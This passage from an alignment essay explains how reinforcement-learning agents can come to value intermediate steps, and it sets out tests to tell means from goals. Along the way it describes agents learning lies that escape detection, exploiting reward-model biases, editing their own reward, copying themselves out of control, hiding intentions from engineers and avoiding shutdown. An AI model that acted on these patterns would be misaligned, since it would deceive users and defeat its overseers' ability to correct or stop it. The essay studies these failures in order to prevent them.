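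The spinach reply suggests testing whether the agent drops a step once it learns that the step no longer leads to anything. If it does, the step was a means. Ngo's view suggests measuring the result by degree. The longer the agent keeps taking the step, and the more it gives up to do so, the more the step is acting as a goal. A tester can measure both without settling what a critic contains.

### Put the step and the reward in different places

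In training, the step and the reward usually occur together. The simplest test separates them and records which one the agent goes to.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues published the first experiments designed to demonstrate this kind of failure. They trained actor-critic agents on simple video games, typically with 100,000 automatically generated levels, and then changed one thing about the levels. The reward function was correct throughout.

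| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line gives the reward | Red line and yellow gem | Went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
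| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The keys and chests experiment comes closest to showing an intermediate step becoming a goal. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce during training, so picking up every key worked very well. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen.

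Collecting extra keys loses the agent fairly little, though. The agents' discount factor was 0.999, so a detour of 50 steps lowers the value of a later reward by only about 5 per cent. An agent that collects spare keys on the way to a chest may have had little reason to learn not to. Leaving a chest unopened is much better evidence that keys have become a goal, because the agent loses the whole reward.

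A test of this kind needs two controls. The first is for luck, because an agent running to the end of a level will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference could have come entirely from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues controlled for luck by making the coin invisible and counting how often an agent would have touched it anyway.

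The second control is for incompetence, since an agent may miss the coin because it can't find its way through the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores agents on the goal they are suspected of having, in levels where that goal conflicts with the real one. Training never used this second score. Agents that did badly on the real goal did well on the suspected one, so they were still capable of pursuing a goal.

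Langosco and colleagues proposed a more formal check, which compares two explanations of an agent's path, that it was heading for a particular square or that it was following a fixed rule about what to do when facing a wall, an empty square and so on. On a small grid, they calculated a probability above 99.9 per cent that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and about 7 per cent for an agent that had only memorised a route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for the video games the researchers showed only that some plausible wrong goal fitted the behaviour.

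The results depend heavily on where the coin is placed during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents went for it far more often. Rohin Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

### Preferences left over from earlier training

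Each of these experiments tested one suspected goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured agents' preferences among 24 objects. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a small maze, then trained 96 of them further with another target. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, usually including at least one it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. Each agent had 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs.

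Training did not require these choices to be consistent, but they mostly were. Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the choices with the formula that reward models use for human preferences. Under this formula, an agent should choose an object that scores 2 more than the other about 88 per cent of the time. In 89.7 per cent of the pairs that the researchers had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. A tester may therefore be able to predict many of an agent's choices from a smaller number of trials.

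Preferences the agent learned in the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the new target didn't have. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new features of the second target. Swapping the order of the stages could then change the agent's final preferences considerably. A retrained agent's good score on the new task is therefore weak evidence that the old goal has gone, so the test has to offer the old target as well.

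It is hard to guess which feature an agent will learn to follow. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line had followed colour. Brown and Young try to predict such preferences from the training history. They represent the agent by a few numbers, simulate how training would change those numbers to increase reward, and use the results to predict the agent's choices. They report accurate predictions even for types of training the method hadn't been fitted to, but so far only for coloured shapes in mazes.

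### Language models

The same kind of test works on language models, where the intermediate step is often getting a grader's approval. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of exploiting a badly designed scoring method, such as packing an answer with the words a grader looks for. When then offered a choice of graders, the trained models tended to prefer less knowledgeable ones, which makes sense for a model seeking high scores but not for one seeking to do good work. But the models learned by imitating examples, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary reinforcement learning produces this preference.

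In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a model about a list of supposed biases in reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also exploited biases from the list that its training had never rewarded. It seemed to be pursuing whatever it had been taught that reward models rate highly, since a set of separate habits wouldn't explain why it exploited the unrewarded biases.

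Four teams who didn't know about the training then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, without access to its internals or training data. This suggests that investigators can miss a goal if they can only talk to the model, although four teams provide only weak evidence. Language models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with a maze agent.

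### Make the outcome worthless

In the first test, the outcome is still valuable, and the agent can go to it instead of the intermediate step. The second test leaves everything in the same place but makes the outcome worthless, which animal psychologists call *devaluation*.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. Rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind without pressing. The researchers then removed the lever and made one of the foods unpleasant by following it with an injection that caused nausea. When they put the lever back, it no longer delivered food. Rats pressed it less if the lever's food had been made unpleasant than if the other food had.

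Both groups had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference. No pellets arrived during the final test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing the lever had bad results. They must have combined two things they already knew, that the lever produced this food and that the food was now bad.

Adams found in 1982 that this could change with practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as before. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain has both a planner, which works out what an action will lead to, and stored values much like a critic's, which change only through experience. The effect of long practice may be less reliable than Adams's result suggests, since Sanne de Wit and colleagues failed to produce it in people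 in five experiments published in 2018.

If an agent stops seeking the step after devaluation, the step was almost certainly a means. If it continues, there are at least two explanations. The agent may value the step for its own sake, or it may be acting on a stored value that it hasn't yet updated.

### Devaluation in the corridor

The three-cell corridor shows how to tell these apart. As before, the discount factor γ is 0.9, leaving by the exit earns 1, and the agent starts in the middle cell. Three agents take the test:

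- **The far-sighted planner** looks three steps ahead, adds up the rewards and has no critic.
- **The critic-guided planner** looks one step ahead and relies on the critic's usual scores of 0.81, 0.9 and 1.
- **The bonus agent** also looks one step ahead, but its designer added a reward of 0.2 for entering the near cell. Its critic has learned scores of 0.99, 1.1 and 1.

All three agents walk straight to the exit. The bonus is too small to make looping worthwhile, so the fault in the third agent's reward function doesn't affect its behaviour.

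The tester now makes the exit worthless and puts a reward of 0.3 in the dead end on the other side. The tester updates the planners with both changes but leaves the critics' scores unchanged. The tester runs the experiment first with learning switched off, as in the final stage of the rat experiment, and then with learning on, using a step size of 1.

| Agent | Learning off | Learning on |
|---|---|---|
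| Far-sighted planner | Goes to the dead end at once | Goes to the dead end at once |
| Critic-guided planner | Moves between the near and middle cells forever | Goes to the dead end after about 20 steps |
| Bonus agent | Moves between the near and middle cells forever | Moves between the near and middle cells forever |

With learning off, the second and third agents behave identically. In the near cell, the critic-guided planner scores leaving at 0 and going back at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it goes back. In the middle cell, it scores the near cell at 0.9 and the far cell at 0.73, so it returns to the near cell. The planner's score for leaving reflects that the exit is worthless, but its critic still rates the cells by their old distance from the exit.

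When learning is on, the critic-guided planner's scores fall as it wanders. After about 20 steps it is in the far cell, where turning back scores 0.28, so it takes the 0.3 instead. The bonus agent's scores settle near 1. Going back and forth earns it 0.9 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.95, measured from the near cell, so more experience will never change its behavior.

Byrnes could reasonably say that both agents wanted the near cell at the start, and the commenter could reasonably say that one of them had an out-of-date forecast. Either way, the engineer can use the test with learning on to find out whether experience will correct the behaviour and roughly how long that will take. If the agent's critic will be frozen after deployment, only the result with learning off matters, because the forecast can no longer be corrected and is as dangerous as the bonus.

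### Let the agent repeat the step

A third test is to let the agent return to the step as often as it likes while the outcome remains available. An agent that uses the step only as a means to the outcome gains nothing by repeating it. Marklund and colleagues discuss an example from Montezuma's Revenge in which a ladder happened to provide these conditions, and the agent stayed on the ladder.

The test is easy to run on agents that use tools. For instance, a tester can give a language model the answer to a question and access to a search engine, then count the searches it makes before replying. A few searches may be sensible checks of the answer, but dozens would suggest that training had rewarded searching.

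Repetition alone doesn't show why an agent keeps returning to a step, so the tester can check the reward recorded on each visit. If the agent keeps getting reward, as it did on the ladder, the reward function is at fault. If it gets none, the critic may be overrating the step, or the policy may just be stuck. Some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents went in circles even though their shaping rewards made circling worthless in the long run.

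An agent can also pass this test and still have the fault. The bonus agent in the corridor leaves straight away when the exit earns 1, because its loop is worth only 0.95. If the tester lowers the exit's reward to 0.9 and lets the agent relearn, it starts to loop. Testers therefore learn more by lowering the outcome's reward gradually than by running a single trial. The reward at which the agent switches shows how much it values the step.

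### Compare the policy with the critic

If goals are in the critic, a tester might be able to identify them from its scores. Langosco and colleagues tried this with CoinRun, showing the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with the coin visible and some without. Its scores were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Although the critic had been trained only on reward from coins, it was responding to the place where they had been during training.

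They also tried to find out which parts of the image the critic was using, by mapping how much a small change to each pixel would alter its score. The wall at the end of the level stood out at least as much as the coin. Dangerous saws sometimes appeared to raise the score, so the researchers looked only at the size of each effect, not whether it was positive or negative. The maps couldn't rule out that the coin had some influence.

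The next experiment compared the critic's scores with the agent's behaviour. The researchers changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic scored the position just in front of the wall highest, so an agent seeking what its critic rated highest would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The policy had learned to move right even though the critic, which shared most of its neural network, had learned to favour the wall.

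So an engineer can't assume that a critic's scores show what goal a policy has learned, at least when the critic helps train the policy but plays no part in its decisions. This evidence doesn't contradict Byrnes's claim, because he was describing an agent that uses its critic to evaluate every plan. The critic's scores do predict that kind of agent's behaviour, but the tester still has to check the scores in situations unlike training.

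### A false belief or a new goal?

Suppose that builders brick up the corridor's exit, and the agent keeps going to the near cell. It may still expect to get out, or it may be after the cell itself. We can write the worth of going there, leaving out discounting, as

w + p × v

where w is what the cell is worth to the agent for its own sake, p is the chance it gives to the exit being open, and v is what leaving is worth. An agent with w = 0, p = 0.8 and v = 1 gets 0.8. So does an agent with w = 0.8 that knows the exit is closed. Both will turn down any alternative worth less than 0.8, so no choice between the near cell and another place can distinguish them.

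Devaluation should distinguish the two agents, because setting v to 0 brings the first agent's total to 0 and leaves the second's at 0.8. But the tester can change only the actual value of leaving, not the agent's estimate of it. If the agent doesn't learn about the change, it carries on as before and looks as if it values the cell for its own sake. The same problem affects p, since an agent may walk up to a brick wall many times without its estimate of p falling much. Every behavioural test of this kind relies on the agent having learned what the tester intended.

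A partial solution is to check for that learning separately. Psychologists offer the rats the spoiled food and confirm that they refuse it. In the corridor, the tester could put the agent beside the exit and offer it an alternative reward of 0.1. If the agent still chooses the exit, it hasn't learned that the exit is worthless, and the devaluation result means little.

The distinction matters because better information will correct the first agent but not the second.

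Reading the agent's internals can help most when its parts are separate. The tester can use the world model to predict what will happen after the agent enters the near cell. If the model predicts an open exit, the agent has a false belief. If it predicts a wall and the planner still chooses the cell, the tester can check the reward function for a bonus and then the critic for an inflated score. With these checks, the tester would have identified the critic-guided planner's problem without waiting 20 steps.

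Many agents have only a policy network, with no separate world model to inspect. Researchers can train a small *probe* to detect from the network's activity whether, for example, the exit is open. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use. A stronger method is to change the activity and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network from Langosco's project, trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. They found that eleven of the network's many channels tracked the cheese's location, and by altering these channels they could partly control where the agent went. The agent was therefore using this information, even though it often ignored the cheese and ran to the corner. They concluded that the network had several goals and pursued different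 ones in different situations.

That reveals more than behaviour alone had, but it doesn't settle whether the agent goes to the corner because it expects cheese there. A network trained only to choose moves may have no separate parts for what it expects and what it seeks. The same activity could then be described as "the cheese is usually in the corner" or as "the corner is good", and further measurements might not favour either description.

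## Correcting the critic, and when correction comes too late

An engineer who can't decide which description of an agent is right can still try to change its behaviour. If the agent has a separate critic and the fault lies there, the simplest remedy is to let the critic keep learning. This removes many stale values, but only if it is tolerable for the agent to make the mistake first and the reward function is worth learning accurately.

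### How experience removes a stale value

Suppose a place used to lead to a reward of 1 and the critic still scores it at 1, but a visit now earns nothing and ends the episode. With a step size η of 0.1, each visit changes the estimate V to

V + 0.1 × (0 − V) = 0.9V

After n visits the estimate is 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.109 after 21 visits and 0.098 after 22.

Correction takes longer when a failure doesn't end the episode. In the corridor with the bricked-up exit, a failed attempt lowers the near cell's score by only a tenth even with a step size of 1, and by a hundredth, to 0.99V, with a step size of 0.1.

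| Step size | Visits until V is below 0.1, if each ends the episode | Attempts until V is below 0.1, if the agent stays where it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 230 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 2,302 |

The agent usually changes course sooner, because it switches once the score falls below that of the next best option. If another place is worth 0.5, this takes seven visits. The agent then stops visiting the old place, so its estimate stays at 0.48, which is still wrong but no longer affects what the agent does.

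Underestimates are harder to remove. If the critic scores a good place at 0.3 and the agent always chooses another place that scores 0.5, the agent never visits the good place and never learns that its score was too low. This is why designers usually make agents take some actions at random during training.

### Plans that an agent can try only once

Now suppose the critic scores a plan at 1, but carrying it out does harm worth −100. One attempt changes the score to 1 + 0.1 × (−100 − 1) = −9.1. The agent would not choose the plan again, but the harm has already happened. A larger step size wouldn't have helped, because the critic learns nothing about the plan until the agent has tried it.

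In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) gives two examples where updating the critic afterwards comes too late. An agent might copy itself out of its developers' control or edit its own reward function. After an edit, the update could even make matters worse, because the new reward would come from the edited function and could train the critic to assign a high value to editing.

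Byrnes expects capable agents to come up with plans like these because inventive plans are, almost by definition, unlike those in training. A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan also tends to pick plans that the critic has overrated.

### Too little updating and too much

Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that training the critic as thoroughly as possible before the agent can do anything irreversible creates the opposite problem. He considers a future agent whose planner and critic both learn continuously. The critic's learning changes what the agent wants, as when the agent tries a new activity and enjoys it. Learning a fact, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, changes the agent's world model but not what it wants.

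If the critic gets too little correction, it keeps wrong values, including outdated ones, but if it gets too much, it fits every flaw in the reward function. Another of Byrnes's posts, *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), gives an example of such a flaw. A designer may intend to penalise lying, but the reward function can penalise a lie only when someone catches it.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each lie and loses 5 if someone catches the lie. Half the agent's lies are clumsy, and people catch half of those. The other half are subtle, and people catch a tenth of them.

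| Critic | Score for a clumsy lie | Score for a subtle lie |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training, when it can't tell them apart | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Later, when it can | −1.5 | 0.5 |

If telling the truth scores 0, the early critic steers the agent away from all lies, while the later critic makes it tell subtle ones. The later critic is better by the usual measure, because it predicts reward more accurately.

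Byrnes does see one advantage in training the critic thoroughly, because the designer can then predict some of what the agent will do by asking what the reward function would rate highly. With less training, the agent's values depend on what it happened to learn first, and perhaps on the random numbers used to start training. Brown and Young's maze agents are a small example, since their final preferences could change when the order of training changed.

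A reader objected that the contrast suggests a safe middle, when an agent can have both problems at once. That seems right, since a critic can learn exactly which lies people miss and still overrate a storeroom the agent has never entered. Byrnes offers the contrast as a way to understand the problem and doesn't claim to have a solution.

### Avoiding an addictive drug

Byrnes's clearest example of an under-updated critic is the many people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking it would strongly activate the brain's reward system, but they act on their learned values, which rate taking it as bad. Some people go further and alter the reward. A person with alcoholism may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effects.

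Most people would call this good judgment, but the programmer who wrote the reward function would see an agent refusing what the function rewards, and perhaps rewriting the function to match its own preferences. If the function was right and the agent's values were wrong, the agent would be blocking its own correction.

Suppose the critic scores a place at −2, although entering it would earn 5 and end the episode, and the agent can get 0 elsewhere. An agent that always takes the best-scoring option never enters. If random exploration takes the agent there during training, with a step size of 0.1, the score rises to −1.3, −0.67, −0.10 and then 0.41 over four visits. The score is then above 0, so the agent starts going there on purpose.

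An agent that understands its own training could deliberately avoid those visits. It could also block updates more directly, by changing its own learning rate or building a successor with different learning code. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that an agent that cares about the distant future generally has reason to protect its current values. For example, a man in the middle of a years-long disarmament project would turn down a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is, because he would then stop working on the project.

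Byrnes considers this a strong tendency rather than a certainty, because people often welcome changes in what they want as they get older. One reader doubted that this example would apply to agents far more capable than people, because most people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them.

### What approval teaches a critic

In *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), Skade considers what a critic would learn if its reward came from human feedback. In his imaginary chatbot, an actor proposes a reply, a world model predicts how the user will respond, and a critic scores the reply based on the world model's internal activity. If the score is too low, the actor tries again. A person rewards replies that seem helpful, harmless and honest.

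At first, the critic might rely on a simple pattern, such as whether the world model predicts that the user will write "great". With more training, it can use more complicated patterns. Skade asks whether honesty would be one of them.

A critic could recognise honesty by comparing the reply with what the world model holds to be true. The world model probably makes this comparison already, since users dislike statements they can tell are false. But predicting users also requires a model of what they believe, so the critic could just as easily compare the reply with the user's beliefs. The two patterns make different predictions in only two cases:

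| The reply is | The user | Honesty pattern predicts | User-belief pattern predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the user believes it | Approves | Approval | Approval |
| False, and the user can tell | Disapproves | Disapproval | Disapproval |
| False, but the user believes it | Approves | Disapproval | Approval |
| True, but the user thinks it false | Disapproves | Approval | Disapproval |

Whenever the two patterns disagree, the user-belief pattern predicts the reward correctly. If users judge replies only by what they believe and are wrong about one statement in 20, the honesty pattern mispredicts one reward in 20. Continued training reduces that error by weakening the honesty pattern. More careful feedback makes users' mistakes rarer, but each remaining mistake still favours the user-belief pattern.

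In Skade's example, approval was meant only as a sign of a good reply, but the critic comes to value whatever produces approval, and the planner pursues that even where it has nothing to do with honesty. Skade also thinks the critic may learn a messy collection of patterns that matches no human concept, and that nobody could then predict what the agent would prefer once it had many more options.

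This is an argument about what training would favour, and Skade advises caution about the details. Today's language models don't have this three-part design. They also begin by learning from human writing, which Skade thinks is probably a large part of why they are mostly nice.

His readers disagreed about how alien the critic would be. One pointed out that the critic learns from a single number at a time, while a world model learns from rich data about the environment, so there is less reason to expect the critic to pick up human concepts. Another replied that the critic works with the world model's concepts, and that many numbers over a long training run can carry a lot of information. This is especially true when another model assigns the rewards by judging replies against detailed written criteria.

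### Stopping the critic's training early

Skade suggests trying to teach the critic good values early, then stopping its training before it learns to value reward directly. In the lying example, this means stopping while all lies still score −0.5.

Stopping early works there because the critic learns that lying is bad before it learns which lies succeed. John Wentworth described a similar hope in 2020, that the intended goal is simpler than the alternatives and so training finds it first. Byrnes doubts this. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require a model of what other people believe, and he expects an agent to learn the rule about getting caught first, because it is more directly connected to people's visible annoyance. If he is right, there is no good moment to stop. For the same reason, he doesn't expect ordinary ways of preventing overfitting to solve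 the problem. He gives no experiment that measures the order, which may well differ from task to task.

A designer could score a set of known lies throughout training and keep a version from before the subtle ones scored above 0. But the set would leave out the subtlest lies, because it can contain only those that somebody has recognised.

A frozen critic also can't correct its stale values. Byrnes worries most about what happens when its concepts stop fitting the world. Suppose it rates "being helpful" highly, and the agent could persuade an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. That is helpful in some senses and not in others. A person would think it over and check how they feel about it, and those feelings come from the reward system they have had all along. The frozen critic has no such source. It might give an almost arbitrary answer, or give every unfamiliar option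 a low rating and leave the agent doing nothing.

Some researchers expect this to end in catastrophe, while others expect an agent that goes wrong gradually or leads to a good future that could have been better. Byrnes leans towards expecting catastrophe but says he has no precise argument for it.

### Updating only in some situations

A designer could also block only some updates. Byrnes thinks human compassion works partly this way. He hypothesises that the brain learns to recognise other people while they are physically present, using built-in detectors for things like faces and voices. When nobody is there, this learning stops, but the brain still uses what it has already learned. This would let people care about a distant friend without gradually learning that the friend's suffering has no consequences for them.

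A designer could apply the same idea to lying by updating the critic only on statements that someone has fully checked. Every lie among them would receive a penalty of 5, so clumsy and subtle lies would both score 1 − 5 = −4. The critic would get no updates from lies that went unnoticed, so it could not learn that they earn reward. The designer would still rely on the critic to treat unchecked statements the same way as checked ones.

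The same mechanism can preserve a mistake. Byrnes compares it with a fear of spiders, in which the thought of a spider triggers fear, which then seems to confirm that spiders are dangerous. Thousands of harmless encounters may not remove the fear. A designer who protects a value from correction has to be right about both the value and the situations in which the critic is allowed to learn.

Limiting the critic's updates could undermine some proposals that work only if the agent optimises its reward closely. A comment on *Reward Function Design* describes one such proposal, a way to rewrite an agent's goal so that people can shut the agent down while it remains useful.

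### Rewards that depend on thoughts

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes "behaviorist" reward functions, which depend only on an agent's actions and the state of the world, from those that also depend on what the agent is thinking. Nearly all reward functions in use are behaviorist, and he argues that they will eventually produce capable agents that behave well only when they might be caught misbehaving.

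He explains the difference with another spider example. Suppose the reward function gives a penalty whenever a large spider is in view. The critic learns to give a low score to seeing a spider, and at first also to knowing that one is nearby but out of sight. But no penalty comes while the spider is out of sight, so the critic gradually unlearns the second low score, as it would any outdated value. With a step size of 0.1, less than a tenth of it remains after 22 such occasions. The agent can then avoid both the penalty and the low score by closing its eyes. If the reward function also penalized the thought of a spider, the low score would last.

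In the case of lying, the reward function would respond to an intention to deceive, whether or not anyone noticed the lie. The designer would need a reliable way to detect that intention inside the agent. Any flaw in the detector would be a flaw in the reward function, and more training would fit the critic to that flaw. The planner could also look for ways to represent a deceptive plan that the detector misses. One reader raised a similar worry, that an agent with a long-term goal would find ways around any value that responds only to the current situation.

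Thoughts are not a safe basis for reward in themselves. A curiosity bonus depends on what the agent can predict, and Byrnes thinks curiosity makes the problem worse. He considers rewards of this general kind necessary if developers use reinforcement learning at all, but not sufficient. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he discusses three ways that copying human social instincts could fail:

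- The agent might care about the wrong set of beings.
- Motives like honesty might depend on a balance of power that wouldn't exist between people and a much more capable AI.
- Goals about the future might eventually crowd out those motives.

People are also an imperfect model. One reader argued that fear of punishment and dependence on others restrain people more than compassion does. Byrnes largely agreed, and said he uses human kindness only as proof that compassionate motives are possible.

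### Setting the critic's values directly

If the critic determines what an agent pursues, an engineer might edit the critic instead of waiting for rewards to train it. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Seth Herd (2023) describes a method for this and calls it pressing a "set value to max" button. The engineer prompts the agent to think about something like helping people get what they want, finds the concepts that become active, and strengthens their connections to the critic.

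Byrnes proposed something similar in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), with "human flourishing" as the concept. Training could continue as long as it never weakened this value or made another one as strong.

Byrnes argues that the agent wouldn't try to satisfy itself by coming to believe, falsely, that people were flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't protect it by persuading themselves that "the moon" means a paper circle on the ceiling. One reader commented that people deceive themselves like this all the time.

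It is harder to know which concept the engineer has found. The active part of the network might represent people flourishing, or someone saying the words "human flourishing". The agent could treat these alike until it became able to produce one without the other. Herd accepts that his proposal doesn't solve this problem, settle what the agent ought to value, or stop its values from shifting later. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the approach since 2023, mainly because the meaning of a concept can change as the agent learns.

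Editing the critic may also not be enough. A reader of Herd's post argued that a person's refusal to take heroin is stored in the actor, because the reward system would respond very well to heroin if the person tried it. Herd replied that when someone thinks through the consequences, the critic controls the decision, because it rates withdrawal and ruin as bad. The effect of an edit therefore depends on how often the agent uses the critic to make decisions. The CoinRun agent ran through a wall that its critic favoured, which shows that a policy can diverge from its critic.

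A more optimistic reply is that agents may not need edited values or human instincts. One reader of *Perils* pointed out that the language model Claude Opus could already reason well about unfamiliar moral questions, using intuitions learned from human writing and later training. Byrnes accepted that the language models of the time were basically fine, but he credited this to their imitation of people and expected reinforcement learning to have more and more influence.

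### Will ordinary debugging keep working?

David Silver and Richard Sutton are more confident that developers can correct agents as they go. Byrnes quotes their plan, in which a neural network combines measurements from the world into a reward that suits the user's goal. If the goal is "improve my fitness", the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user then says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the reward function to correct any misalignment.

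Byrnes agrees that something like this works today. Engineers train an agent, watch what it does, and if they don't like the result, turn it off and change the reward or the environment. When a boat goes in circles, they can add rewards along the course or remove the targets. This doesn't require a general theory of reward design, and he expects it to keep producing impressive and profitable systems for some time.

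He objects that a sufficiently capable agent would plan around the engineers' intervention as it would any other obstacle, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. An agent that expects engineers to stop it might hide its intentions or make copies of itself, and the engineers would see nothing to fix. Debugging has the same limit as the critic because both depend on failures that have already happened. It works as long as those failures are visible and the engineers can recover from them.

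Marklund and colleagues make a milder objection that doesn't depend on deception. If their AI therapist kept patients doing short exercises, a responsible company would notice and correct it. But the therapist might then pursue another intermediate goal, which would need another correction. They would prefer a method that prevents all faults of this kind. Byrnes's objection goes further, because it gives a reason to expect that correction will eventually become impossible, not just that a lot of it will be needed.

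Engineers also need to know what the agent was after, and they may not be able to infer this from its behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, concluded that the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored. The agents could have wanted that understanding as a way to pass or for its own sake.

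### An agent that keeps preparing to shut down

Every method of correction depends on being able to stop the agent. People usually expect an agent to resist being stopped because nearly any goal is easier to achieve while the agent is running. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". The agent could resist even if it didn't value its own survival, because it has to stay on to fetch the coffee.

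Marklund and colleagues describe a different route. Suppose people want the agent to shut down, so they approve of steps toward shutdown. A reward function that conflates reward with value then rewards the steps themselves. The agent can collect that reward repeatedly while it stays on, but it can shut down only once.

For example, suppose an office agent is meant to save its open files and switch itself off at the end of the day. Its learned reward function gives 0.5 for saving a file and 1 for switching off, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Saving and then switching off is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Saving and reopening a file forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.6, so the agent never switches off.

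Marklund and colleagues say that such an agent treats self-preservation as an end in itself, but their own description suggests that the preparations are the end and that the agent stays on so it can continue them. Staying on is a means in both arguments, but it serves a different goal in each.

In the office example, the designer can remove the incentive by using potential-based shaping, which penalizes the agent for reopening a file. This remedy wouldn't help in the coffee example, where the reward function may contain no mistake and the agent still has a reason to keep running.

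The argument about preparations is untested. Marklund and colleagues present it as a hypothetical case, and their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. An experiment could compare the two explanations by recording what an agent does when it can begin shutting down. An agent that needs to stay on for some other task should avoid starting, while one that earns reward for the preparations should start repeatedly and never finish.
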